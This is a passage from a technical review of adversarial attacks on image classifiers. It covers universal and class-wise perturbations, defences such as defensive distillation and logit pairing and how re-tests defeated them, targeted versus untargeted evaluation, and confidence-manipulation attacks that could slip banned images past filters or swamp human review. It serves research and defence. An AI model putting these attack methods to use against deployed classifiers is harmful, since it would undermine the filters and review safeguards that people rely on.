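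Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that the patterns also behave like objects in some respects. They cut random squares out of targeted universal perturbations, and the squares that worked best alone were those in which people could recognise the target, such as a bird's head. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas per-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

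Another of their experiments limits the comparison with real features. They gave each training image a random target label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the relabelled images, so the perturbation was the only link between image and label. They then tested the network on unaltered photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy was 74.5% with a separate perturbation for each image, 34.3% when each perturbation was computed from 16 images, and 23.2% with universal perturbations.

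So a universal perturbation contains a strong signal for the network it was built on, but much less of what helps a network recognise real members of the class. This may be because a pattern has to rely on a few very strong cues to override any photograph. Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations produced their target label on other networks less often than per-image ones did. Similarly, except when transferred between VGG-16 and VGG-19, the "sea lion" perturbations changed 35–60% of labels on other networks but produced "sea lion" at most 1.6% of the time.

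### Perturbations for some classes only

A perturbation can also be universal within one class. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed a separate pattern for each ImageNet label, meant to make the network misclassify images of that class. They removed the network's nonlinear steps, which leaves a linear classifier with one weight vector $u_j$ per label. The pattern for class $i$ moves every pixel by the full budget, away from $u_i$ and towards the average of the others:

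$$v_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u_j - u_i\right)$$

The attack needs no images and takes seconds. At an L-infinity budget of 10, it changed 34–52% of labels on five ImageNet networks. On VGG-16, a per-image attack aimed at the nearest wrong label succeeded 99.4% of the time, and one aimed at the average of all other labels succeeded 96.2% of the time. Most of the drop came from replacing the image's own gradient with the fixed linear weights, which cut the rate to 46.0%.

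Fooling rates again varied widely around the average. On VGG-16, the attack fooled the network on fewer than 20% of images in 77 classes and on more than 80% in 37 others.

The attacker has to know an image's true class to choose the right pattern. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to stop the network from outputting "class $i$" can add pattern $i$ to every image, for example to get banned pictures past a filter.

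This attack fixes the source class and leaves the wrong label open. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes patches by Benz and others that fix both. They redirect images of certain classes to chosen labels and are meant to leave other classes alone. This is the source/target goal of Papernot and colleagues, except that the condition on other classes makes no sense for a single image. Measuring success therefore requires both the share of source-class images that get the chosen label and the share of other images that keep theirs. For example, a patch that makes a network label 80% of stop signs as speed-limit signs would be hard to notice if 95% of other signs kept their labels, but easy to notice if only 30% did.

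A universal perturbation computed from images of a single class is still not much like a per-image one. When Park and colleagues repeated their training experiment with such perturbations, accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 23.9%.

### Why per-image robustness covers universal attacks

A per-image attacker can always reuse a universal perturbation, so a network's robust accuracy against ideal per-image attacks is at most its robust accuracy against universal attacks with the same norm and budget. If its true per-image robust accuracy is 46%, no universal perturbation within that budget can push its accuracy below 46%, whether or not the attacker has a target label.

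The argument doesn't work in reverse, and it assumes ideal attacks. A weak per-image attack can make a network look more robust than a good universal attack does, as in Poursaeed and colleagues' results on VGG-16. The argument also doesn't cover patches, which are far outside any small perturbation budget.

A defender could therefore use ordinary adversarial training without a separate defence against universal attacks. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so a defender concerned only with universal perturbations would be giving up accuracy for protection they don't need.

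### Repairing the image before classifying it

The first dedicated defence, proposed by Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it. This network is trained to alter incoming images so that the classifier gives them the same labels as their clean versions. A separate detector uses the changes made by this network to determine whether an image was attacked. The classifier receives the altered image if an attack is detected and the original otherwise, because altering clean images could reduce accuracy by 1–2%.

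Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2018) computed 50 universal perturbations per classifier with the original algorithm, each with a fooling ratio of at least 80%, and kept ten of them for testing. To get more training data for the network that repairs perturbed images, they mixed the remaining 40 into synthetic perturbations, which take little computation to make.

The defence reached a headline "defense rate" of 97.5% on GoogLeNet. This score is the classifier's accuracy on the test images with the defence in place, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Only half the test images were perturbed. With no defence, the clean half would keep its accuracy and the perturbed half would keep about a fifth, for a score of roughly 60%. The defence therefore raised the score from roughly 60% to 97.5%. The score fell to 73.8% in the worst case when the perturbations came from a different network than those used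 in training.

All the test perturbations also came from the same algorithm as the training ones. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked the defended GoogLeNet with perturbations from their own method. The repair network performed very poorly against these, and several simple image transformations protected the classifier better. Akhtar and colleagues had noted that an attacker who knows the repair network can compute gradients through it and the classifier together, and had suggested keeping the repair network secret.

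### Training against one shared pattern

Experiments on MNIST by Gupta and colleagues suggest why ordinary adversarial training also helps against universal perturbations. On a normally trained network, the per-image perturbations lay mostly in a few shared directions, and random vectors from the top five directions fooled the network on 36% of images. On an adversarially trained network, the figure was 1.7%.

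Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, also found ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, though the containment argument makes it less of a surprise. Their own method is a compromise in which small groups of training images share one perturbation. An invented case with four images and two possible perturbations shows the effect on the loss:

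| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under perturbation P | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under perturbation Q | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An attacker who must use one perturbation for all four images does best with Q, for an average loss of 2.5. If images 1 and 2 share one perturbation and images 3 and 4 share another, the attacker picks P for the first pair and Q for the second, and the average is 3. If the attacker can choose a perturbation for each image, the average is 3.5. Training on shared perturbations therefore still guards against a loss at least as high as any universal attack can cause, but overestimates that loss less than per-image training does. Mummadi and colleagues report high robustness to universal perturbations with a smaller drop in accuracy on unaltered images. On street scenes, their networks matched adversarially trained ones on unaltered images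 and resisted universal perturbations better.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained against the universal attacker directly:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i + v, y_i)$$

The method keeps one perturbation $v$ and improves it as the network learns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on a fixed set of perturbations. Computing the gradient for the network's parameters also yields the gradient for the input, so updating $v$ and the parameters together takes almost no more computation than normal training. Per-image adversarial training with PGD needs several extra gradient computations for every batch.

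This kind of training does not guarantee robustness to per-image attacks at the same budget. In the four-image example, a network that has learned to withstand P and Q when either is applied to all the images could still fail on each image under another perturbation that works only on that image.

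## 2016–2026: how the choice of goal changed the measured strength of defences

A defence's score depends on the attack used to test it, including the goal the tester gives that attack. Several defences that looked strong between 2015 and 2018 did badly when other researchers re-tested them. Some of the first tests had used a goal that was too hard for the attacker, while others had used an attack that was too weak for any goal. Researchers took some years to tell these two faults apart.

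### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described the first of these defences in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from the ordinary labels, but its softmax divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

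A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The cat picture's logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at $T=1$ and about (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) at $T=100$. The defender trains the second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities instead of the labels, then sets the temperature back to 1 for everyday use. Training on these softer targets was meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the input.

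The researchers tested the defence with JSMA, which aims at a chosen label. They took 100 test images from each dataset and aimed each image at all nine wrong labels, allowing at most 112 changed values per attempt:

| Chosen label reached, out of 900 attempts | No distillation | $T=20$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 1.34% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 18.23% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% amounts to four successful attempts. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The following summer, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added an untargeted test. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, fooled the ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and the network distilled at $T=100$ less than 1.5% of the time. The defence now seemed to work against both targeted and untargeted attacks.

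Both results came from rounding. A network that trains at temperature 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, because the flattened softmax gives confident answers only when the logits are that large. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives these large logits. If the cat picture's logits become 195, 69 and 0, the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-55}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly (1, 0, 0). It also stores their derivatives as zero, so an attack that relies on them gets no information about how to change the image.

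JSMA in its original form uses logits, which don't have this problem, but the defence's designers used probabilities instead when they attacked distilled networks. The original form also fails on these networks, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. It will reject a pixel that helps the target if the same pixel raises the logit of a label the network would never predict anyway, say from −40 to −20. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger.

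Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the attack with small modifications. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, took derivatives of the probabilities, and scored pixels individually by a difference instead of in pairs by a product. The repaired attack made distilled MNIST networks output the chosen label in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which they report as 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn against reading much into that comparison because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network.

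Their stronger attacks, which minimise the distance to a chosen label, then succeeded on every image under all three norms. Since nothing failed, the L2 distances show what the defence was worth:

| Average L2 distance | Nearest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
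| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation roughly doubled the size of the perturbation an attack needed, though a perturbation of 0.60 spread over 3,072 values is still hard to see.

### Did the chosen label get past distillation?

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that defensive distillation stops untargeted attacks but cannot stop targeted ones, however simple. Most accounts instead attribute the success of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on this defence to the attacks' sophistication.

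They started from an experiment by Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, who distilled networks at $T=50$. On MNIST and on a set of letter images, the untargeted fast gradient sign method usually left pictures for the distilled network completely unchanged, because the gradient had vanished. The targeted version of the same one-step method, aimed at the next digit up, had a usable gradient, and the distilled networks proved about as vulnerable as the others. (On photographs of house numbers even the untargeted version worked.)

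Katzir and Elovici explain the difference by the gradient of the loss. For each logit, the gradient is that label's probability, minus 1 if the loss is for that label. On the distilled network the cat picture has probabilities (1, 0, 0). An untargeted attack uses the loss for "cat", whose gradient is (1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0). A targeted attack uses the loss for "ship", whose gradient is large, (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, −1). Stepping against it lowers the cat logit and raises the ship logit. To check this, the researchers trained networks to separate two MNIST digits and distilled them at $T=30$. The one-step and iterative untargeted attacks mostly failed, and the targeted versions of both succeeded.

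Their evidence does show that the attacks didn't need to be sophisticated. Carlini and Wagner's first attack had already suggested this, since it was a repaired version of an old one. The claim about goals is much weaker, and the two-digit experiment counts against it. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted goals are the same, so the goal can't explain why one attack worked and the other didn't.

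The loss explains why the untargeted and targeted attacks gave different results. Let $q$ be the probability of the wrong digit. The untargeted step pushes the two logits in the proportions $(-q, +q)$, and the targeted step pushes them in the proportions $(-(1-q), 1-q)$. These steps have the same direction and differ only in length. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign, so with exact arithmetic both versions would produce the same altered image. But distillation made $q$ so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which left the untargeted attack with no gradient to follow.

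An attacker who wants any error can also avoid the problem without choosing a target label. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks lost their apparent robustness when attacked with perturbations made on another model, including untargeted ones. Katzir and Elovici themselves describe a similar transfer attack. Each of Carlini and Wagner's successful targeted attacks also produced a wrong label, so distillation did not protect against an attacker who wants any error.

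Some targeted attacks also fail on distilled networks. Katzir and Elovici treat JSMA as an exception and attribute its failure to an "untargeted" half that tries to lower the true label's probability. But the derivative of the target's probability with respect to its logit, $F_t(1-F_t)$, also vanishes when $F_t$ is almost zero. The one-step targeted attack avoids this because it uses the logarithm of the probability, whose slope stays near 1. Carlini and Wagner report that the L-BFGS attack fails too, although it is targeted and uses a logarithmic loss. Software differences may explain this, since a program that rounds the probability to zero before taking its logarithm loses the gradient that a combined formula would keep. Carlini and Wagner also found that the fast gradient sign method kept failing after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

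Katzir and Elovici also argue that a network which blocks targeted attacks must lose its ability to learn, because a targeted attack uses the same kind of gradient as training. This argument rules out hiding that gradient as a defence, but it doesn't show that a small perturbation must succeed. A strong gradient at the logits gives the attacker a direction but doesn't determine how far the image must move. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples learned well and still classified more than 89% of digits correctly under their attack.

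### Label leaking

Defensive distillation made untargeted attacks look weak by removing their gradient. Adversarial training with a one-step attack can make them look weak by another route, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls label leaking. Its researchers trained Inception v3 on ImageNet images that they had altered with the fast gradient sign method, then tested it with the same method. The network did better on the attacked photographs than on the clean ones:

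| Accuracy of two adversarially trained networks | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with a step away from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained and tested with a step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The untargeted step is computed from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In a linear classifier with two labels, for example, the one-step perturbation is the same pattern for every image of one class and the reverse of that pattern for the other. A network trained on these patterns can tell the class from the pattern and ignore the image. A label counts as leaked when the network correctly classifies the adversarial version of an image made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it.

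"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports label leaking in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.3, it affected only 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

Switching to a targeted attack prevents label leaking, but the attack can also stay untargeted if the formula uses the network's own predicted label instead of the true one, as the researchers recommend. They found no leaking with iterative attacks, probably because several small steps produce a more varied pattern that is harder to recognise.

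The same paper shows how far one defence's score can move with the attack. This table gives accuracy at a budget of 16 for an ordinary Inception v3 and for one trained on steps towards the least likely label:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77–78% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, away from the true label | 25.9% | 23.2% |
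| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Testing with only the one-step attack would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The iterative untargeted attack would have put the network's accuracy at 23%, but the iterative attack with the harder, targeted goal shows that it is at most 1.5%. So a targeted attack can be the better test even when the tester is interested in any error, provided that every wrong label counts as a success.

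### Logit pairing and random targets on ImageNet

By 2018 nobody had made adversarial training with a multi-step attack work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained Inception v3 this way and added a second ingredient. Their method penalises the network when an image $x^{(i)}$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ receive different logits:

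$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(Z(x^{(i)}),\, Z(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\right)$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial-training loss over a batch of $m$ images, $L$ measures the difference between the two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label both the original image and the altered one as, say, a husky. The penalty also teaches it to treat the altered image as more similar to its original than to any other husky.

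Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks for both training and testing. They cite an argument by Athalye and others that accuracy under untargeted attack means little on ImageNet, because such attacks can swap one dog breed for a very similar one. They tested with eight attacks, each aimed at a random label or the least likely one, with a perturbation budget of up to 16 out of 255 and at most ten steps. They reported the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, which was 27.9% with logit pairing, 3.9% with adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

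Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network released with the method's public code. Raising the number of attack steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy, and they then ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets, the network gave the target label for 98.6% of images and the true label for 0.6%. With an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

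The two goals gave almost the same result once the attack ran long enough, so the original test had mainly been too short. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps to reach the same place. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives the same diagnosis in its title. Kannan and colleagues told the testers that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released, so the re-test refutes the claimed robustness of the released network but only casts doubt on the published figure.

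Engstrom and colleagues still object to the choice of goal. Forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so a defence that resists only random targets is weaker than one that resists every error. They argue that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet was meant for people demonstrating attacks, and that Kannan and colleagues applied it to defence, where it makes the task easier. The same problem affects training. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues define it, trains the network on the perturbation that most raises the loss on the true label, and a perturbation that lowers the loss on a randomly chosen label may be far from that worst case.

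The next prominent ImageNet defence, published by Xie and colleagues in 2018, combined adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds blocks to the network that smooth its internal feature maps. They again measured accuracy under a targeted attack, which aimed each photograph at a random label. The attack took many steps, which fixed the earlier problem of too few steps but left open how the choice of goal affected the result. In 2019 Qin and colleagues trained networks so that the loss is nearly linear around each image, and they tested their ImageNet models with untargeted attacks. Accuracy under one kind of attack doesn't establish accuracy under the other, even at the same budget.

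Accuracy measured against random-target attacks can be much higher than true robust accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack can reach 200 of the 999 wrong labels on every image. A random target is then reachable about 20% of the time, so the targeted attack fails on about 80% of attempts. The true robust accuracy is zero, because every image can be misclassified. An attacker who tried ten random targets on each image would succeed on about 89% of images, and one who tried twenty would succeed on about 99%.

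A different network could produce the same 20%. If the attack could reach every wrong label on a fifth of the images and none on the rest, random targets would again succeed 20% of the time, and the robust accuracy would be 80%. A 20% success rate for one random target therefore shows only that the share of images an attacker could make the network misclassify is between 20% and 100%. The test is more informative if the attacker tries many targets on each image and the tester records whether any succeeded, but that is a test of the untargeted goal.

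### Which mistakes should count

Engstrom and colleagues' position is based on the attacker choosing the goal, which a defender rarely knows. An attacker who only needs to get a banned picture past a filter can use the nearest wrong label, so a defence that looked strong against random targets may fail at once. A robust accuracy that counts any wrong label as an error also covers every other goal. If 60% of images keep the right label against the best possible attack, no choice of target can succeed on more than 40%.

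Kurakin and colleagues objected that untargeted attacks can produce trivial errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Where many labels are near-synonyms, much of the untargeted error may be confusions that no user would mind. Untargeted evaluation at a large perturbation budget can also hide progress, because every network's accuracy falls close to zero and a real improvement against serious errors doesn't show.

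Random targets don't isolate serious errors well. For a photograph of a dog, 119 of the 999 possible targets are other breeds, so about 12% of random targets are still dogs. The rest are a mix of dangerous and harmless mistakes, in proportions that depend on the dataset's labels.

Zhang and Evans proposed a more direct solution, cost-sensitive robustness, in 2018. The defender writes down a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{y,t}$ is the harm done when an attacker turns an input of class $y$ into label $t$. Zhang and Evans adapted an existing method for training provably robust networks so that training concentrates on the harmful changes. They tested only small models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how well the method would work on ImageNet, where 1,000 labels would give the matrix nearly a million entries.

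The matrix is useful even without the training method, since it can express the goals that earlier sections kept separate. If every entry off the diagonal is 1, all errors count equally and the score is ordinary robust error. If only one column contains ones, the score counts only errors that produce a single target label. If only one cell contains a 1, the score counts only a source-target attack.

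In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries to fool two classifiers on the same ten photographs of dogs. The attacker can make classifier A mistake eight of the dogs for another breed but can cause no other errors. The attacker can make classifier B label four of them "airplane" but cannot make it confuse breeds. Ordinary robust accuracy is 20% for A and 60% for B, so B ranks higher. If confusing two breeds costs 0.05 and calling a dog an airplane costs 1, the total cost is 0.4 for A and 4 for B, so A ranks higher. The ranking now depends on the chosen costs, and a tester could choose costs that favour a particular defence. But the costs are at least stated, whereas the weighting in a random-target test is equally arbitrary but unstated.

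The 2019 testing guide by Carlini and colleagues advises researchers to run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks have the easier task in theory, but many of them lower the score of the correct label while targeted attacks raise the score of another, and either method can find adversarial examples that the other misses. A tester who runs both can still count any wrong label as a failure of the defence.

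### Targeted losses in untargeted tests

In 2019 Gowal and colleagues built this idea into a single procedure, the multi-targeted attack. For each wrong label $t$, it runs PGD to raise the difference between that label's logit and the true label's:

$$\max_{t \neq y}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\; \left(Z(x+\delta)_t - Z(x+\delta)_y\right)$$

If the result is above zero, some label scores higher than the true one and the image counts as misclassified. With ideal attacks, this is exactly the untargeted goal. Each run is also easier than a full targeted attack, because the target only has to score higher than the correct label, even if a third label scores highest. Carlini and Wagner's objective requires the target to score higher than every other label.

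The method can find errors that one untargeted run misses. For example, a picture might have logits of 3 for cat, 0 for dog and 2.5 for ship, and an attacker might be able to change one pixel by at most 0.3. Brightening the pixel by $d$ raises the dog logit by $11d$ and lowers the ship logit by $1.5d$. Darkening it does the opposite, and the cat logit stays at 3. The starting probabilities are about 0.60 for cat, 0.03 for dog and 0.37 for ship. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to brightness is therefore $11 \times 0.03 - 1.5 \times 0.37$, or about −0.2, so the untargeted attack darkens the pixel. At the limit the ship logit reaches only 2.95, and the attack fails. An attack aimed at "dog" brightens the pixel instead, raises the dog logit to 3.3 and succeeds.

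Here the untargeted loss steered the attack towards the label that already had a high probability, but a different wrong label was nearer. With a random starting point, the untargeted attack would succeed in a little under half of the runs. Targeting each label in turn always succeeds, but it takes one run per label.

That price is small with ten labels and very large with a thousand. In 2020 Croce and Hein therefore limited the number of targets when they assembled AutoAttack. Its four attacks run in this order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

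1. An untargeted version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size.
2. The same method with a targeted loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, aimed at the same number of targets.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients and keeps random changes to square patches of the image if they help.

The targeted runs use a loss that Croce and Hein designed to survive the trouble that distillation had caused. In its untargeted form it is

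$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and the third-highest logit. For the original cat picture this gives −(1.95 − 0.69)/(1.95 − 0), or about −0.65. If training had made all the logits 100 times larger, the numerator and denominator would grow together and the value would still be −0.65, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would have vanished. The targeted form puts the chosen label in place of the best rival and adjusts the denominator to match.

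Choosing targets by logit can still miss the nearest label. In the dog-and-ship example, "dog" is the nearest label but has the lowest logit of the three. AutoAttack would try both wrong labels in that example, but on ImageNet it leaves out 990 wrong labels, which is how the two photographs that Melamed and colleagues found could withstand it.

Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 usually count any wrong label as a success for the attacker and use targeted losses for part of the search. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under such attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The standard score treats all wrong labels as equally serious, so it still doesn't address the objection about harmless errors that ImageNet researchers raised in 2016.

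## 2018–2026: attacks that change only the model's confidence

Confidence reduction was the first of the four goals named in 2015 and received the least attention. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in the survey *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*, wrote that the literature had not explored it and that it is useful in active learning, where people label the examples a model is least sure about. Later papers repeated the goal without testing it. For example, Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo (2024), in *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a way to make a network more uncertain but run no experiment.

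A likely reason, also from the 2018 survey, is that most publications judged attacks and defences by accuracy. An attack that lowers the confidence of a correct "cat" prediction from 0.97 to 0.60 leaves accuracy unchanged. Confidence reduction also has no natural success rate, because under the 2015 definition even a fall from 0.97 to 0.96 would count as a success.

### When confidence decides who looks

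A model's confidence matters when a later step depends on it. Suppose a system accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a person. Of 1,000 cases, it gets 950 right, each with confidence 0.97, and 50 wrong, each with confidence 0.60.

| | Cases sent to the person | Errors accepted without review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Right answers moved to 0.60 | 1,000 | 0 | 95% |
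| Wrong answers moved to 0.97 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Both | 950 | 50 | 95% |

In the last row the person spends the day confirming correct answers, and every answer the system accepts by itself is wrong.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) classifies these attacks using security terms from 2006. Raising the model's uncertainty attacks the system's availability, and lowering it attacks the system's integrity. The paper's example of an availability attack involves a hospital whose software decides whether a patient's data is sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who makes the software unsure about every patient overloads the hospital with unnecessary tests.

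### Reordering the answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack called ACE (attack on confidence estimation) that works in both directions at once. If $\hat{y}$ is the label the network gives image $x$, the attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient of that label's probability:

$$x' = x \mp \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F(x)_{\hat{y}}\right)$$

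The sign is minus if the predicted label is right, which lowers the confidence, and plus if it is wrong, which raises it. If the step changes the prediction, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step works, it leaves the image unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

The attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's answers as a stand-in. But some attackers wouldn't need to know the right answers. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "refuse".

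One way to measure the damage is to rank the model's answers by confidence and compute the error rate when a user accepts only the most confident ones. This error rate is the selective risk, and the share of answers accepted is the coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. With four answers, of which only the least confident is wrong, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If an attack makes the wrong answer the most confident, the risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC rises to 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases.

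The table shows the AURC on ImageNet when the attacker knows the model:

| Budget, on a 0–1 scale | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 with adversarial training | ResNet-50 | Ten ResNet-50s averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 0.00005 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| 0.0005 | 0.292 | 0.145 | 0.269 | 0.134 |
| 0.005 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.511 |

At the largest budget, the attack brought EfficientNet-B0's AURC to 0.553, close to the worst possible value. The model mislabels 22.3% of the photographs, so if every wrong answer ranked above every right one, its AURC would be $0.223 \times (1 + \ln(1/0.223))$, or about 0.558. Under the attack, a user who accepted only the 20% most confident answers would have received almost nothing but errors.

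After the halving, the largest perturbation budget averaged only 0.0026 on EfficientNet-B0, less than one brightness step of an ordinary image file. Such a file can't store the smaller changes in the table, so those rows assume the attacker feeds numbers directly into the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked without access to the model, building perturbations on ten ResNet-50s and querying the victim only for its labels. With a budget of 0.05, which halving reduced to about seven brightness steps, they raised EfficientNet-B0's AURC to 0.301.

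ACE needs only a small perturbation because it doesn't have to push any image across a decision boundary. It only has to change how the images rank by confidence, and it partly succeeds as soon as one wrong answer ranks above one right answer. A standard attack that barely crosses the boundary produces a low-confidence answer, which a review threshold would catch unless the attacker accepts a larger perturbation to get a larger margin, as Carlini and Wagner's κ allows.

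Networks designed to abstain were vulnerable too. One version of SelectiveNet, which learns when to refuse an answer, had an error rate of 0.67% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, and the rate rose to 8.29% under attack.

### Calibration attacks

AURC depends only on the order of the answers. If an attack lowered every confidence score but kept the ranking, the AURC would stay the same, although the reviewer would be swamped. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, used a measure that registers this. A model is well calibrated if its answers at a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

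$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total.

They defined four attacks, all of which must leave the predicted label unchanged. The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the predicted label and the next most probable one. The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted label's probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack, like ACE, makes the model underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong. The random attack picks an arbitrary confidence score for each image, which does less damage but looks more natural.

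They attacked a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a vision transformer (ViT) with 93.5%, without using gradients:

| | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: average confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
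| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

ECE is a poor guide to the harm done by the overconfidence attack, which even improved the ViT's ECE. In the 1,000-case example, moving the wrong answers to 0.97 lowers ECE from 0.059 to 0.02, because confidence is now 97% on every case and the system is right 95% of the time. But the reviewer no longer sees any of the errors. With the ResNet-50, more than half of the errors would also pass a 0.90 threshold, because the network mislabels 12% of the images and its average confidence of 0.996 means that at most about 4% can be below 0.90.

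ECE also hides the direction of the error, so Ledda and colleagues use a signed version.

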